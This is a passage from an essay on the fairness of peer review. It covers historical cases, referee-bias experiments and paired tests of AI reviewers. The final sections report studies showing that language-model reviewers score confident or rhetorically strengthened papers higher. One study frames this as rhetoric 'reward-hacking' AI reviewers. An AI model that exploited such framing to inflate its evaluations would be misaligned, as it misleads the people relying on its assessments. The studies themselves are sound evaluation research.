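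Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was flawed, although the theorem is true. The repair used an idea that was not in the manuscript. The referees helped by finding exactly where the argument failed and confirming how much of it still held.

An outsider whose proof had the same gap would probably not have been given six referees or a year to fix it. Some of that difference is reasonable, since Wiles's record made it more likely that he could repair the proof. The sound chapters were better evidence of this than his academic post. They would have counted just as much for an unknown author, but only after somebody had spent a summer checking them. Heegner's proof had a much smaller problem, but in the 13 years between his paper and his death, nobody asked him the kind of question Katz asked Wiles.

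### Deolalikar's P versus NP paper

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a paper of about 100 pages claiming that P is not equal to NP. This would mean that computers cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. According to Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*, computer scientists usually groan at such claims, but Deolalikar was a recognised scientist with novel ideas from promising areas. An early blog post by the computer scientist Richard Lipton, *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP* (2010), praised Deolalikar's command of the literature and called the paper "a serious effort".

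The argument concerned k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves k variables. A computer can solve this quickly when k = 2, but nobody knows a quick method for larger k. Deolalikar claimed to prove that none exists, based on how complicated the set of solutions can be.

Experts tested Deolalikar's claimed proof that P≠NP by asking whether the same reasoning would also prove something false. Lipton (2010), in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, says he often uses this test on his own ideas. If the argument about k-SAT never makes essential use of k being greater than 2, it would also show that 2-SAT can't be solved quickly, which is false. A reader can use this test to learn that a long proof must fail without knowing which line is wrong.

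Deolalikar replied that the solutions of 2-SAT can be described with relatively few "parameters", but those of 9-SAT and beyond cannot. Readers of the blog complained that he had never defined "parameter" precisely. One added that the reply was circular. We know 2-SAT has a simple description because we already know how to solve it, and k-SAT might also have one that nobody has found. Ruling that out would have meant assuming what Deolalikar was trying to prove. The vague definition, which may look like a fault of presentation, made it unclear whether a necessary step of the proof existed.

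Lipton (2010), in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*, soon published a letter from Neil Immerman, an expert on the branch of logic that Deolalikar's paper used. Deolalikar had described quick computations in a logical language, then restricted the language in ways that he believed would still cover all of them. Immerman showed that two of the assertions behind this belief were false. The restricted language leaves out some of the problems that computers can solve quickly, so even if every other step were correct, the paper would not have shown that k-SAT is beyond all quick methods.

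Terence Tao posed three questions on Lipton's blog: whether the proof worked after minor changes, whether it worked after major changes, and whether its general strategy had any hope. After Immerman's letter, Tao answered the first two with a definite no and the third with "probably not". In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson gives two reasons for the consensus: the similarity to easier problems and Immerman's objections. He credits the readers who worked this out within days.

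The paper also had typos, which readers collected on a wiki. When most of them remained in a third draft, one reader supposed that Deolalikar was very busy. That was a sensible response, though the plumber could hardly expect readers to be as charitable. The typos were not among the reasons for rejecting the proof.

### Newman's energy machine

Joseph Newman, a self-taught inventor from Mississippi, applied for a patent in 1979 on an electrical machine that he said produced more energy than it consumed. The United States Patent Office refused the application because such a machine would be a perpetual motion machine, and Newman sued. He had statements from engineers who had seen the machine work. The court appointed a former head of the Patent Office to examine the evidence, and he concluded that it supported Newman.

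The judge was not convinced and ordered Newman to hand over the machine for testing. In 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, found that the machine took in more power than it put out in every condition it tested. Newman objected to the way the Bureau had connected the machine, but the courts upheld the refusal of his patent.

Newman's supporters had probably misread their instruments, since the machine's current came in sharp pulses that are hard to measure with ordinary meters. The error was critical because the claim rested entirely on the measured energy surplus. It could be found without considering Newman's lack of training or his supporters' credentials.

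Newman's claim was extremely unlikely to be true because it contradicted the conservation of energy, and the patent examiner had good grounds for refusing it without a test. The test was still useful because the Bureau's figures gave Newman's investors and followers a reason to doubt him that did not depend on trusting physicists in general. It also gave Newman a specific finding that he could try to answer, which Heegner never had.

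### Why famous vindications say little about the odds

People with unconventional claims often compare themselves to Wegener or Galileo. These comparisons suffer from *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging a whole group by those that passed some filter. We remember Wegener because he turned out to be right, while few people remember the wrong theories that specialists dismissed in the same decade.

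Suppose historians can name 20 claims that specialists dismissed and later accepted. Those mistakes would be 10% of all dismissals if specialists had dismissed 200 claims, but 0.01% if they had dismissed 200,000. The 20 stories would read the same in either case, so a reviewer can't use them to set starting odds.

The list of vindications is also incomplete. Heegner's reputation recovered because Stark happened to prove the same theorem, and Royen's proof spread because Richards and then Latała and Matlak took it up. A correct claim that never finds such a reader stays dismissed and looks the same as a wrong one. The known vindications are therefore only a minimum for the number of wrongful dismissals, and the share of dismissed claims that were correct is unknown.

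These cases also don't supply a likelihood ratio. Heegner and Royen show that terse writing and an obscure journal can accompany a correct proof, but not how often they accompany wrong ones. Similarly, Deolalikar's paper shows only that polished work can contain a critical error.

Klartag's email contained three supposed proofs, and one was right. That is far better than the odds of 1 to 99 assumed for the plumber, but three attempts at one conjecture aren't enough to estimate how often outsiders in general are right.

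### What happened to rejected manuscripts

Studies that follow every manuscript submitted to a journal are less prone to this bias because they include the failures. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals rejected 946 of them, 722 without sending them to referees. Siler and colleagues then counted citations to the manuscripts that were eventually published somewhere.

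On average, manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those rejected after review, and manuscripts with lower referee scores also received fewer citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited manuscripts, 12 of them without review.

That result sounds worse than it is. The journals rejected 94% of everything, so if they had drawn the accepted manuscripts by lot, they would have had about a 40% chance of rejecting all 14:

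(946 / 1,008)¹⁴ ≈ 0.41

The true figure is somewhat lower, because manuscripts that were never published could not collect citations. Random selection would also have put about ten of the 14 among the immediate rejections. The journals therefore did no better than chance at picking out the most cited papers, but 14 papers are too few to show that they did worse. It is still surprising that editors who could, on average, recognise weaker work missed all 14, especially since publication in a leading journal itself tends to attract citations.

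EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a summary for science editors, says that methods that raise the average quality of published work may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. A reviewer who penalises every departure from normal practice could raise the average but still reject the few papers that matter most.

Other studies also found that rejected papers were generally cited less. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared rejected papers with others in the journals that eventually published them, because rejected papers often end up in less prominent journals, which could explain their lower citation counts. The rejected papers still received 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in those journals. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed papers rejected by a journal of social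 simulation. Those that later appeared in other journals averaged about 14 citations, against 34 for the articles the journal had accepted, though citation counts varied widely among the rejected papers.

For professionals, rejection usually only delays publication. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* found that 243 of 331 rejected articles (73%) later appeared in 84 other journals, on average about nine months later than the articles the first journal accepted. An outsider who doesn't know those journals, or who has asked only one AI reviewer, may never get a second opinion. None of these studies reports separate results for outsiders, so we can't use their averages as starting odds for the plumber.

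Citations also measure attention, which is a poor guide to whether a paper is right, because researchers cite papers to criticise them as well as to build on them. *The Lancet*, one of the three journals in Siler and colleagues' study, published Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between a childhood vaccine and autism, and retracted it in 2010. The paper has more than a thousand citations, mostly from authors who reject it, so it would count as one of the journal's successes in a study of this kind.

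Correct work can also get few citations because few people read it. Patterson's review mentions only one reference to Heegner's paper before 1966, a brief one in a Princeton seminar. A citation count taken ten years after publication would have made the paper's dismissal look justified. *Applications of Royen's Gaussian Correlation Inequality in high-dimensional testing* (October 2026) still describes Royen's result as fundamental but not very well known among statisticians.

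## Keeping scrutiny even: what experiments on human referees show

Heegner's first reviewers made little effort to follow his proof, and they might have tried harder if a famous professor had written it. To test for this kind of bias, experimenters send referees two versions of one manuscript that differ only in the result, the treatment, the author's name or the quality of the English, and compare the reports. Both versions contain the same mistakes, so if referees report more of them in one version, their scrutiny is uneven.

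### Mahoney's accidental test

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 referees of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology a manuscript about an invented experiment on preschool children. The manuscript addressed a dispute of the time about whether children who win prizes for solving puzzles lose interest in puzzles once the prizes stop. Behaviourists, who rely heavily on rewards to change behaviour, almost all denied this.

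Mahoney randomly assigned the referees to five versions with the same introduction and methods. In one, the rewarded children stayed interested. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves so that the children lost interest. A third version had no results. The last two had ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as supporting the behaviourist view in one version and as contradicting it in the other.

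The manuscript also contained a mistake Mahoney had not intended. According to the methods section, the experimenters divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, but every version with results had a table showing 12 children. The plumber's 84 and 48 homes are the same kind of mismatch.

Mahoney got 67 reviews back. The ratings below run from 0 to 6, and the group sizes for the first three versions are calculated from his percentages and the total.

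| Version | Referees | Mentioned the slip | Methods rating | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 12 | 3 (25%) | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Unwelcome results | 14 | 10 (71.4%) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 14 | 5 (35.7%) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, welcome discussion | 13 | 7 (53.8%) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, unwelcome discussion | 14 | 4 (28.6%) | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The large gap between 25% and 71.4% comes from only 26 people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 4.7% that chance alone would produce a gap this large. If one more referee in the first group had mentioned the slip, that figure would have been about 11%. In the two mixed versions, referees mentioned the slip more often when the discussion took their side, which is the opposite pattern, although that difference could easily be chance.

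The ratings are harder to dismiss. Referees rated word-for-word identical methods 4.2 when they liked the results and 2.4 when they didn't. Among those who read clear results, the methods rating had a correlation of 0.94 with the final recommendation. An editor reading the unfavourable reports would have thought the experiment was badly designed.

### Errors planted on purpose

A later experiment used larger groups and deliberate errors. Science News' *Journal bias* describes how Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, and his colleagues invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half continued for 24 hours afterwards. Surgeons disagreed about which approach was better, so either answer would have been useful to them. One version of the manuscript reported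 that one treatment did better, and the other reported no clear difference. Both contained the same five subtle errors in the same places.

Leopold's team randomly assigned 238 referees from two journals to the positive or the no-difference version, and 210 returned reviews. Referees found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version. They scored the identical methods sections at 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the no-difference version. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publishing it, compared with 80.0% for the no-difference version.

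Most of the gap in recommendations came from one journal, where the figures were 98% and 71%. At the other they were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The referees also knew that they might receive a test manuscript that year, which may have made them more careful than usual.

When a trial finds no difference, referees have reason to ask whether it included enough patients to detect one. That might justify a more cautious recommendation, but it doesn't explain why referees overlooked more of the same five errors in the positive version. Even the stricter group missed more than four-fifths of the errors.

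### An orthodox drug and a homeopathic remedy

Unlike these two experiments, a 2000 study described by the journalist Geoff Watts involved a treatment that most specialists reject. For the study, Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow wrote a short report on an invented placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant. In one version the suppressant was hydroxycitrate, an orthodox drug, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur. Homeopathic remedies are often so dilute that little or none of the original substance remains.

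The team sent the report to 398 referees on the headed paper of a nutrition journal that Garrow edited. Half the referees got each version, and the team analysed 141 completed forms. The odds of a favourable rating for importance were about three times as high for the orthodox version. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.25, so the true difference could be slight or very large. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 67 for the orthodox version and 57 for the other. None of the referees' scores for eight particular aspects of the report, including its methods and reliability, differed significantly between versions.

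Watts suggests the referees couldn't find specific faults in the homeopathic version and followed a gut dislike. Garrow was surprised that the gap was so small. He thinks a sound trial of an unconventional treatment has a good chance of getting into an orthodox journal. In his view, journals publish few such trials because researchers carry out few.

In *Biased Reviewers?*, Green objects that the experiment did not account for whether the unconventional treatment was scientifically plausible. Bayes' rule supports him up to a point. Suppose trials like this one give a positive result for 80% of treatments that work and 5% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 16. If the orthodox drug's odds of working were 1 to 4 before the trial, a positive result raises them to 4 to 1, a chance of 80%. If the homeopathic remedy's odds were 1 to 999, the same result raises its chance to only about 1.6%.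 So a referee who believes the drug result and doubts the homeopathic one is being consistent.

The claim's implausibility does little to justify the low marks for importance, however. The scale ran from "trivial even if true" to a major contribution, so referees were meant to rate importance as if the result were right. If homeopathic sulphur did suppress appetite, chemists would have a great deal to explain, and the discovery would matter far more than another diet drug. The referees probably let their doubts about the claim lower this rating anyway. They seem to have mostly kept those doubts out of their scores for the methods, though 141 forms are too few to rule out a small difference.

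### How many errors referees find at all

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, gave 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, three test papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average the referees found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two of the three groups of referees received training between papers, either face to face or from a self-study package, but the training made little difference.

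Referees most often found biased randomisation, meaning the trial did not allocate patients to treatments fairly by chance. More than 60% of the referees who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Finding the error may have persuaded referees to reject the paper, or those who already disliked the paper may have read it more closely.

William Baxt and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 1998, when they sent referees of an emergency medicine journal an invented migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors.

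| Recommendation | Referees | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

These referees reported a larger share of the major errors than of the minor ones, so they weren't putting trifles ahead of serious faults. But 68% of them failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions. A referee can find this critical error by comparing the two.

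Some referees see more flaws than they report. *Times Higher Education* published a letter from one who had unknowingly taken part in an earlier *BMJ* test with eight planted errors. He had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. The three flaws he listed would have counted as a poor score, although they were enough to reject the paper.

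The same doubt applies to the experiments on uneven scrutiny. Some of Mahoney's referees may have noticed the eight children but kept quiet because they liked the paper and assumed it was a typing error. An editor would still receive a list of faults for one version and not the other, so the effect would be much the same.

When referees report fewer than a third of the major errors, the number they report depends heavily on how hard they looked. A paper with four reported errors may be no worse than one with two. An editor can easily forget this when comparing an outsider's manuscript with a professor's.

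### Names and affiliations

In the best-known experiment on authors' reputations, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci changed the names and institutions on 12 articles by psychologists at leading departments to invented ones, then resubmitted the articles to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. Three journals recognised the articles. The others rejected eight of the remaining nine, and 16 of the 18 referees recommended rejection. Many of these referees cited serious flaws in the methods, which the original referees had evidently accepted.

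Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments revised in January 2026, gives several reasons for caution about Peters and Ceci's experiment. The articles may have looked dated by the time they were resubmitted. The new affiliations were also odd. One of them, the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", would worry a referee more than an ordinary minor university would. Peters and Ceci had also planned to resubmit rejected papers under famous names for comparison, but they had to stop after an editor discovered the experiment.

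These journals rejected about 80% of submissions anyway. If each of nine papers has an 80% chance of rejection, the journals will reject at least eight of them about 44% of the time:

9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2 + 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.44

The result is still surprising, because one would expect papers that had already passed review to do better than the average submission. But it doesn't show how much of the change came from the names and how much from new referees.

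Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, ran a much stronger test. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had written a finance paper together. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Across these three groups, 313 referees sent reports. Of those who saw Smith's name, 22.6% recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw Inoua's.

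Referees can't always verify a paper's results, so Boudreau argues that they may reasonably treat an author's record as a clue to the paper's quality. That could justify some difference in how much the referees trusted the data. But the names also changed their ratings of whether the data supported the conclusions, which a referee can judge by reading the paper. Compared with no name, Smith's name clearly raised those ratings, and Inoua's lowered them by a barely statistically significant amount.

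The penalty for an unknown author may be smaller in ordinary reviewing. When the invitation named Inoua, the reviewers who accepted were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. With this self-selection included, the difference between Inoua's name and no name was no longer significant, although Smith's advantage remained. An AI reviewer can't decline the plumber's manuscript, so he wouldn't benefit from this self-selection.

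Anonymising papers helps less when it is voluntary. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher had begun encouraging authors to anonymise their papers, and reported that first authors with greater prestige, measured by their citations, were less likely to do so.

### Imperfect English

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested the effect of awkward English, which outsiders' manuscripts often have. They took four abstracts about language and speech and edited one version of each into standard academic English. For the other version, one Chinese speaker translated the abstract into Chinese and another translated it back. The experimenters then corrected any change in scientific meaning but left awkward phrases such as "development of the tone in bilingual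 child".

Researchers rated the scientific quality of the abstracts on a five-point scale. Awkward English cut the odds of a higher rating to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. This estimate is very uncertain, with a p-value of .048 and a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 0.07, a drastic penalty, to 0.99, practically none.

Only 37 of the study's 102 respondents rated every abstract, and another 16 rated some. A fault in the survey gave half the participants all four abstracts in standard English, so only two abstracts appeared in both forms. When Politzer-Ahles and colleagues compared just those two, the penalty was no longer significant, though another analysis that they thought better suited to the data did support a penalty. They call the results inconclusive. They also didn't check whether readers understood both versions equally well, or test misspellings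 like the plumber's.

Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an older experiment in which Scandinavian referees received a paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version more highly and more often missed the statistical and other minor errors planted in it. English is the usual language of leading medical journals, so it may have made the paper seem more professional. If so, outsiders are at a disadvantage, because referees search their rough writing for errors more closely than they search polished work by others.

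### Evidence of little or no bias

Some studies find much less unevenness. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed 745 reports of controlled trials submitted to *JAMA*, a leading medical journal. After adjusting for study quality and other features, it found that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for negative ones, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96. That interval is compatible with no bias or with a fairly large one. Researchers chose what to submit, so the positive and negative trials may have differed in ways that nobody measured.

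Novelty does not always count against a paper either. In 2022 Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues published an analysis of more than 27,000 submissions to biology and physics journals, measuring novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in a paper's references were. The most novel fifth of submissions had an acceptance rate 6.5 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth. The gap for conventional references was larger, at 16.3 points, so the journals seemed to favour new ideas that were well connected to familiar work.

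An experiment on grant proposals found the opposite. In a 2016 paper, Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned proposals to medical researchers, who gave highly novel ones lower scores. The findings may differ because a proposal has no results to reassure a doubtful referee. A paper can also contradict specialists without citing an unusual mix of references. The plumber cites little except metallurgy papers, so he would probably score low on novelty by Teplitskiy's measure, although his claim contradicts what corrosion specialists believe.

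Boudreau concludes in his review that the experiments don't show peer review to be highly ineffective. In his view, it is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work, and much depends on who the referees are. He describes a 1970s exercise in which new panels reassessed 150 applications to the US National Science Foundation. Their average scores correlated with the originals at 0.60 to 0.66, but the funding decision would have changed for 25% to 30% of the applications. Two fair panels can therefore reach different verdicts on the same work, so an outsider can't infer bias from one rejection.

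### Stronger evidence or a harder search

Asking for more evidence for an unconventional claim isn't always prejudice, though critics of referees sometimes treat it that way. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 99 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach an even chance, while a claim that starts at even odds needs none to get there. A reviewer who asks the plumber for a second person's leak count, but not someone who confirms what many studies have found, may be applying the same standard to both.

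Searching harder for errors in an unlikely claim can also be reasonable. The danger lies in how the reviewer interprets the search. Suppose that 40% of right papers and 60% of wrong ones contain a certain kind of slip. A referee who searches hard notices it 71% of the time, and one who skims notices it 25% of the time, roughly as in Mahoney's two groups. The likelihood ratios are then:

| | Slip found | No slip found |
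|---|---|---|
| Hard search | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Skim | 0.67 | 1.06 |

A slip counts equally against a paper whether the referee searched hard or skimmed, because the chance of noticing it is the same in right and wrong papers and cancels out. Finding no slips raises the odds that the paper is right by a quarter after a hard search, but hardly changes them after a skim. The referee therefore goes wrong by skimming a paper whose conclusion they like, finding nothing, and crediting it as though the search had been thorough.

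Referees could correct for uneven scrutiny if they knew how hard they had looked for flaws, but Mahoney's referees lacked that self-knowledge. He asked them to predict how closely they would agree with one another about the methods, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Their average guess was 0.69, and the actual figure was 0.03.

A reviewer can also count the starting odds twice if they affect how hard it looks for errors. Suspecting that the plumber is probably wrong, it reads his paper more closely than usual and finds six slips. It then concludes that his paper must be worse than one in which it found two, but it may have found the extra four only because it spent longer looking.

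### Fixing the checks in advance

The simplest protection is to decide what to check before reading the result. The American Society for Microbiology's *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* gives similar advice to human referees, recommending that they set their criteria beforehand and not change them midway. For the plumber's paper, an AI reviewer could write this list from his question and a description of his method:

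- Does the number of homes agree throughout, and does the paper account for every home visited?
- Do the percentages follow from the counts?
- How did he choose the homes?
- Did the homes with and without the additive have pipes of similar age?
- Did whoever counted the leaks know which homes had the additive?

Asking reviewers specific questions is better than asking them to rate the methods, since Mahoney's referees barely agreed on their methods ratings. For example, two reviewers who disagree about whether a study is "rigorous" can still agree that its table lists 48 homes.

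Mahoney suggested going further and asking referees to judge a study's relevance and methods without seeing the results. In his experiment, referees who saw no results recommended the manuscript about as favorably as those who saw results they liked. They may have been fair or just lenient. Even without seeing the results, referees could still prefer one outcome. One wrote that the paper would merit publication only if the rewarded children got worse.

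An AI reviewer can hide results more easily than a journal can. One copy of the model can remove the author's name, the findings and any sentence that reveals them, and a second copy can assess what remains. The second copy should then see the full paper, because some errors, such as an impossible mean, appear only in the results.

A surprising result may also suggest a check that nobody thought of in advance. Newman's claim that his machine produced free energy was a good reason to ask whether ordinary meters could measure its sharp pulses of current. The reviewer should add such a check, record that it came after the result, and apply it to conventional work that depends on the same kind of measurement.

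That comparison is worth making for the whole list. Suppose the specialists believe the additive is harmless because of a three-month laboratory study of new copper pipe. If the reviewer asks whether the plumber followed his homes for long enough, it must ask the same about the laboratory study, which could not have detected leaks that take years to develop. This wouldn't make the plumber's count more reliable, but the consensus against him would be weaker than it looked, so the starting odds that he is right should rise.

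The reviewer can also check whether it would hold the same slip against a welcome finding. Following Mahoney's method, it can swap "with additive" and "without additive" throughout the plumber's paper and give the new version to a fresh copy of the model. The swapped paper would report that the additive protects pipes, which specialists may not expect either, so a version in which both groups leak equally may be a better test. If the reviewer calls the mismatch between 84 and 48 homes a typing error in one version and evidence of incompetence in another, it should rejudge every version by how the missing 36 homes could affect the conclusion.

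None of these experiments tested whether a list of questions fixed in advance makes scrutiny more even. Gentler measures have achieved little. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve referees' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding referees to use reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on how completely the papers were reported. A referee can ignore a reminder, but whoever sets up an AI reviewer can require it to answer every question on the list, and give the passage that supports each answer, before it writes a verdict.

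## Testing an AI reviewer for sensitivity to presentation

Mahoney could show each referee only one version of his manuscript, because anyone who saw two would have noticed the trick. A fresh copy of a language model has no memory of earlier reviews, so one copy can review the plumber's paper with the missing r and another can review it with the spelling corrected. A *paired test* compares the two scores to find out whether presentation alone changes them.

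### How a paired test works

The tester makes two versions of a paper that differ only by an edit that leaves the content unchanged. For the plumber's paper, one version could spell "corrosion" with one r and the other with two. Both should keep his conflicting figures of 84 and 48 homes. If the tester also corrected the figures, a higher score might be due to that correction rather than the spelling.

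The tester then checks that the content is the same in both versions. This takes seconds when the only difference is a missing letter, but a language model that rewrites a whole paper may drop a caveat or strengthen a claim. Software can measure how similar two texts are, but it would probably score two pages as almost identical even if they differed by a number or a "not". Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the pairs.

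Next, fresh copies of the AI reviewer score each version several times, because the same model often gives the same text different scores. Let σ be the standard deviation of its scores for one unchanged paper. If it reviews each version k times, chance alone gives the difference between the two average scores a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/k)

A difference less than about twice this size could easily be noise.

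In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimated σ by having six models review ten papers ten times each. On a ten-point scale, σ was 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. To detect an effect of 0.4 points on the plumber's paper alone, a tester would need about 12 reviews of each version from Claude and about 77 from Gemini.

One review of each version is enough to measure an average effect across hundreds of papers, because most of the noise cancels out. With Claude reviewing both versions of 504 papers, the noise in the average difference falls to about 0.03 points. Such a test can reveal a general tendency in the reviewer, but it can't show whether the wording changed a particular paper's score.

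A tester should also include a change that ought to affect the score, such as removing the evidence. Otherwise, a reviewer that gave every paper the same score would appear perfectly fair.

### Confident and cautious wording

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues applied the paired test to 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a more confident version and a more cautious version of each paper, with instructions not to change the claims, results or numbers. Six models then reviewed the versions separately. In the table, a paper counts as accepted if its score is above 4.5, and the percentages are shares of the 504 papers.

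| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

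The confident version won more often than the cautious one, by a factor ranging from 1.3 (Gemini) to 7.0 (Claude). Gemma and Qwen almost never changed their decisions, but only because they scored nearly every paper far above the threshold.

Wording did not cause all of the changed decisions. When Claude compared two other styles, it accepted only one version of 16% of the papers, favoring each style about equally often. Those changes were probably mostly noise. The net shift of about 18 percentage points (21.0% minus 2.8%) is the better measure of the effect of confidence.

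Most of the effect seems to come from penalizing caution rather than rewarding confidence. The original papers contained 1.5 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", per thousand words. The cautious versions contained 13.6 and the confident ones 0.8, so the cautious versions were much further from normal writing. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions above the originals, while Claude and Gemini scored them below. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also added emphatic words to the cautious versions for three of the models, and the scores fell further.

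Heavy hedging can change what a paper claims, which would make some of the penalty fair. In one of the study's examples, "evaluate" becomes "attempt to assess", and an attempt can fail. A program that estimates whether two texts agree on the facts scored the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1, the lowest of any style, though the score rose to 0.935 after the hedging and emphatic words were removed. If the plumber writes that the additive "may" cause leaks, he claims less than if he writes that it does, and a reviewer could reasonably call the weaker claim less important.

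That defence doesn't work for soundness, because a weaker claim needs less support. With the same evidence, the cautious version should be at least as sound as the confident one. Yet all six models gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness and evidence as well as for significance, which means they counted a claim's tone as part of its support.

### Native and non-native English

The same 504 papers were also rewritten in styles that linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English. The style made very little difference. The native style won between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as the non-native one, and none of the six preferences was statistically significant. Four of the models gave the native style slightly higher marks for clarity, which language should affect.

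To check that the test could have detected a preference, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then favoured the native version 6.8 times as often, and Claude did so 4.3 times as often. One careless paragraph in an AI reviewer's instructions can therefore create a language bias.

The result is only mildly reassuring for the plumber, because the rewriting instructions ruled out spelling and grammatical mistakes in both styles. The non-native versions therefore read like the work of a professional with a slightly narrower vocabulary. They were much more polished than the awkward abstracts that Politzer-Ahles and colleagues gave to human readers.

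A model that agrees with human reviewers can still show these effects. Claude's scores for the original papers were closer to the average human score than a typical human reviewer's were, but Claude also had the strongest preference for confident wording.

### Six features of rhetoric

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the different ways a paper can sound impressive. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly across the range of human reviewers' ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each paper to strengthen or weaken one of six features at a time. Further rewrites changed all six together, bringing the total to 4,200 manuscripts. Five AI reviewers scored them.

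Rewriting a paper may change its score regardless of the rewriter's aim. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore compared the strengthened version with both the weakened version and the original. The table shows the average change in overall score from the original, in points.

| Feature | Strengthened | Weakened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the reported evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
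| Breadth of the stated scope | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Vocabulary hardly mattered, which fits the weak effect of native-style English. The features that mattered concern how strongly authors present their own results. For novelty and scope, modest wording lowered scores more than bold wording raised them. The effects were no smaller for papers that human reviewers had rated highly, so underselling good work still lowered its score.

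Some of these rewrites may have changed more than tone. The rewriters could reorganise text, captions and tables, and the automatic checks covered only structural items such as citations, equations and code. Playing down a comparison with earlier methods, for example, may make it harder for a reader to see what the paper achieved. Even so, changing how a paper framed its novelty and evidence affected its marks for soundness and contribution more than its marks for presentation.

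Li, Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce this sensitivity with strict instructions, which required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average score fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, but sensitivity to rhetoric did not consistently change. The gap for evidence framing widened from 0.46 to 0.72, while the gap for scope stayed about the same.

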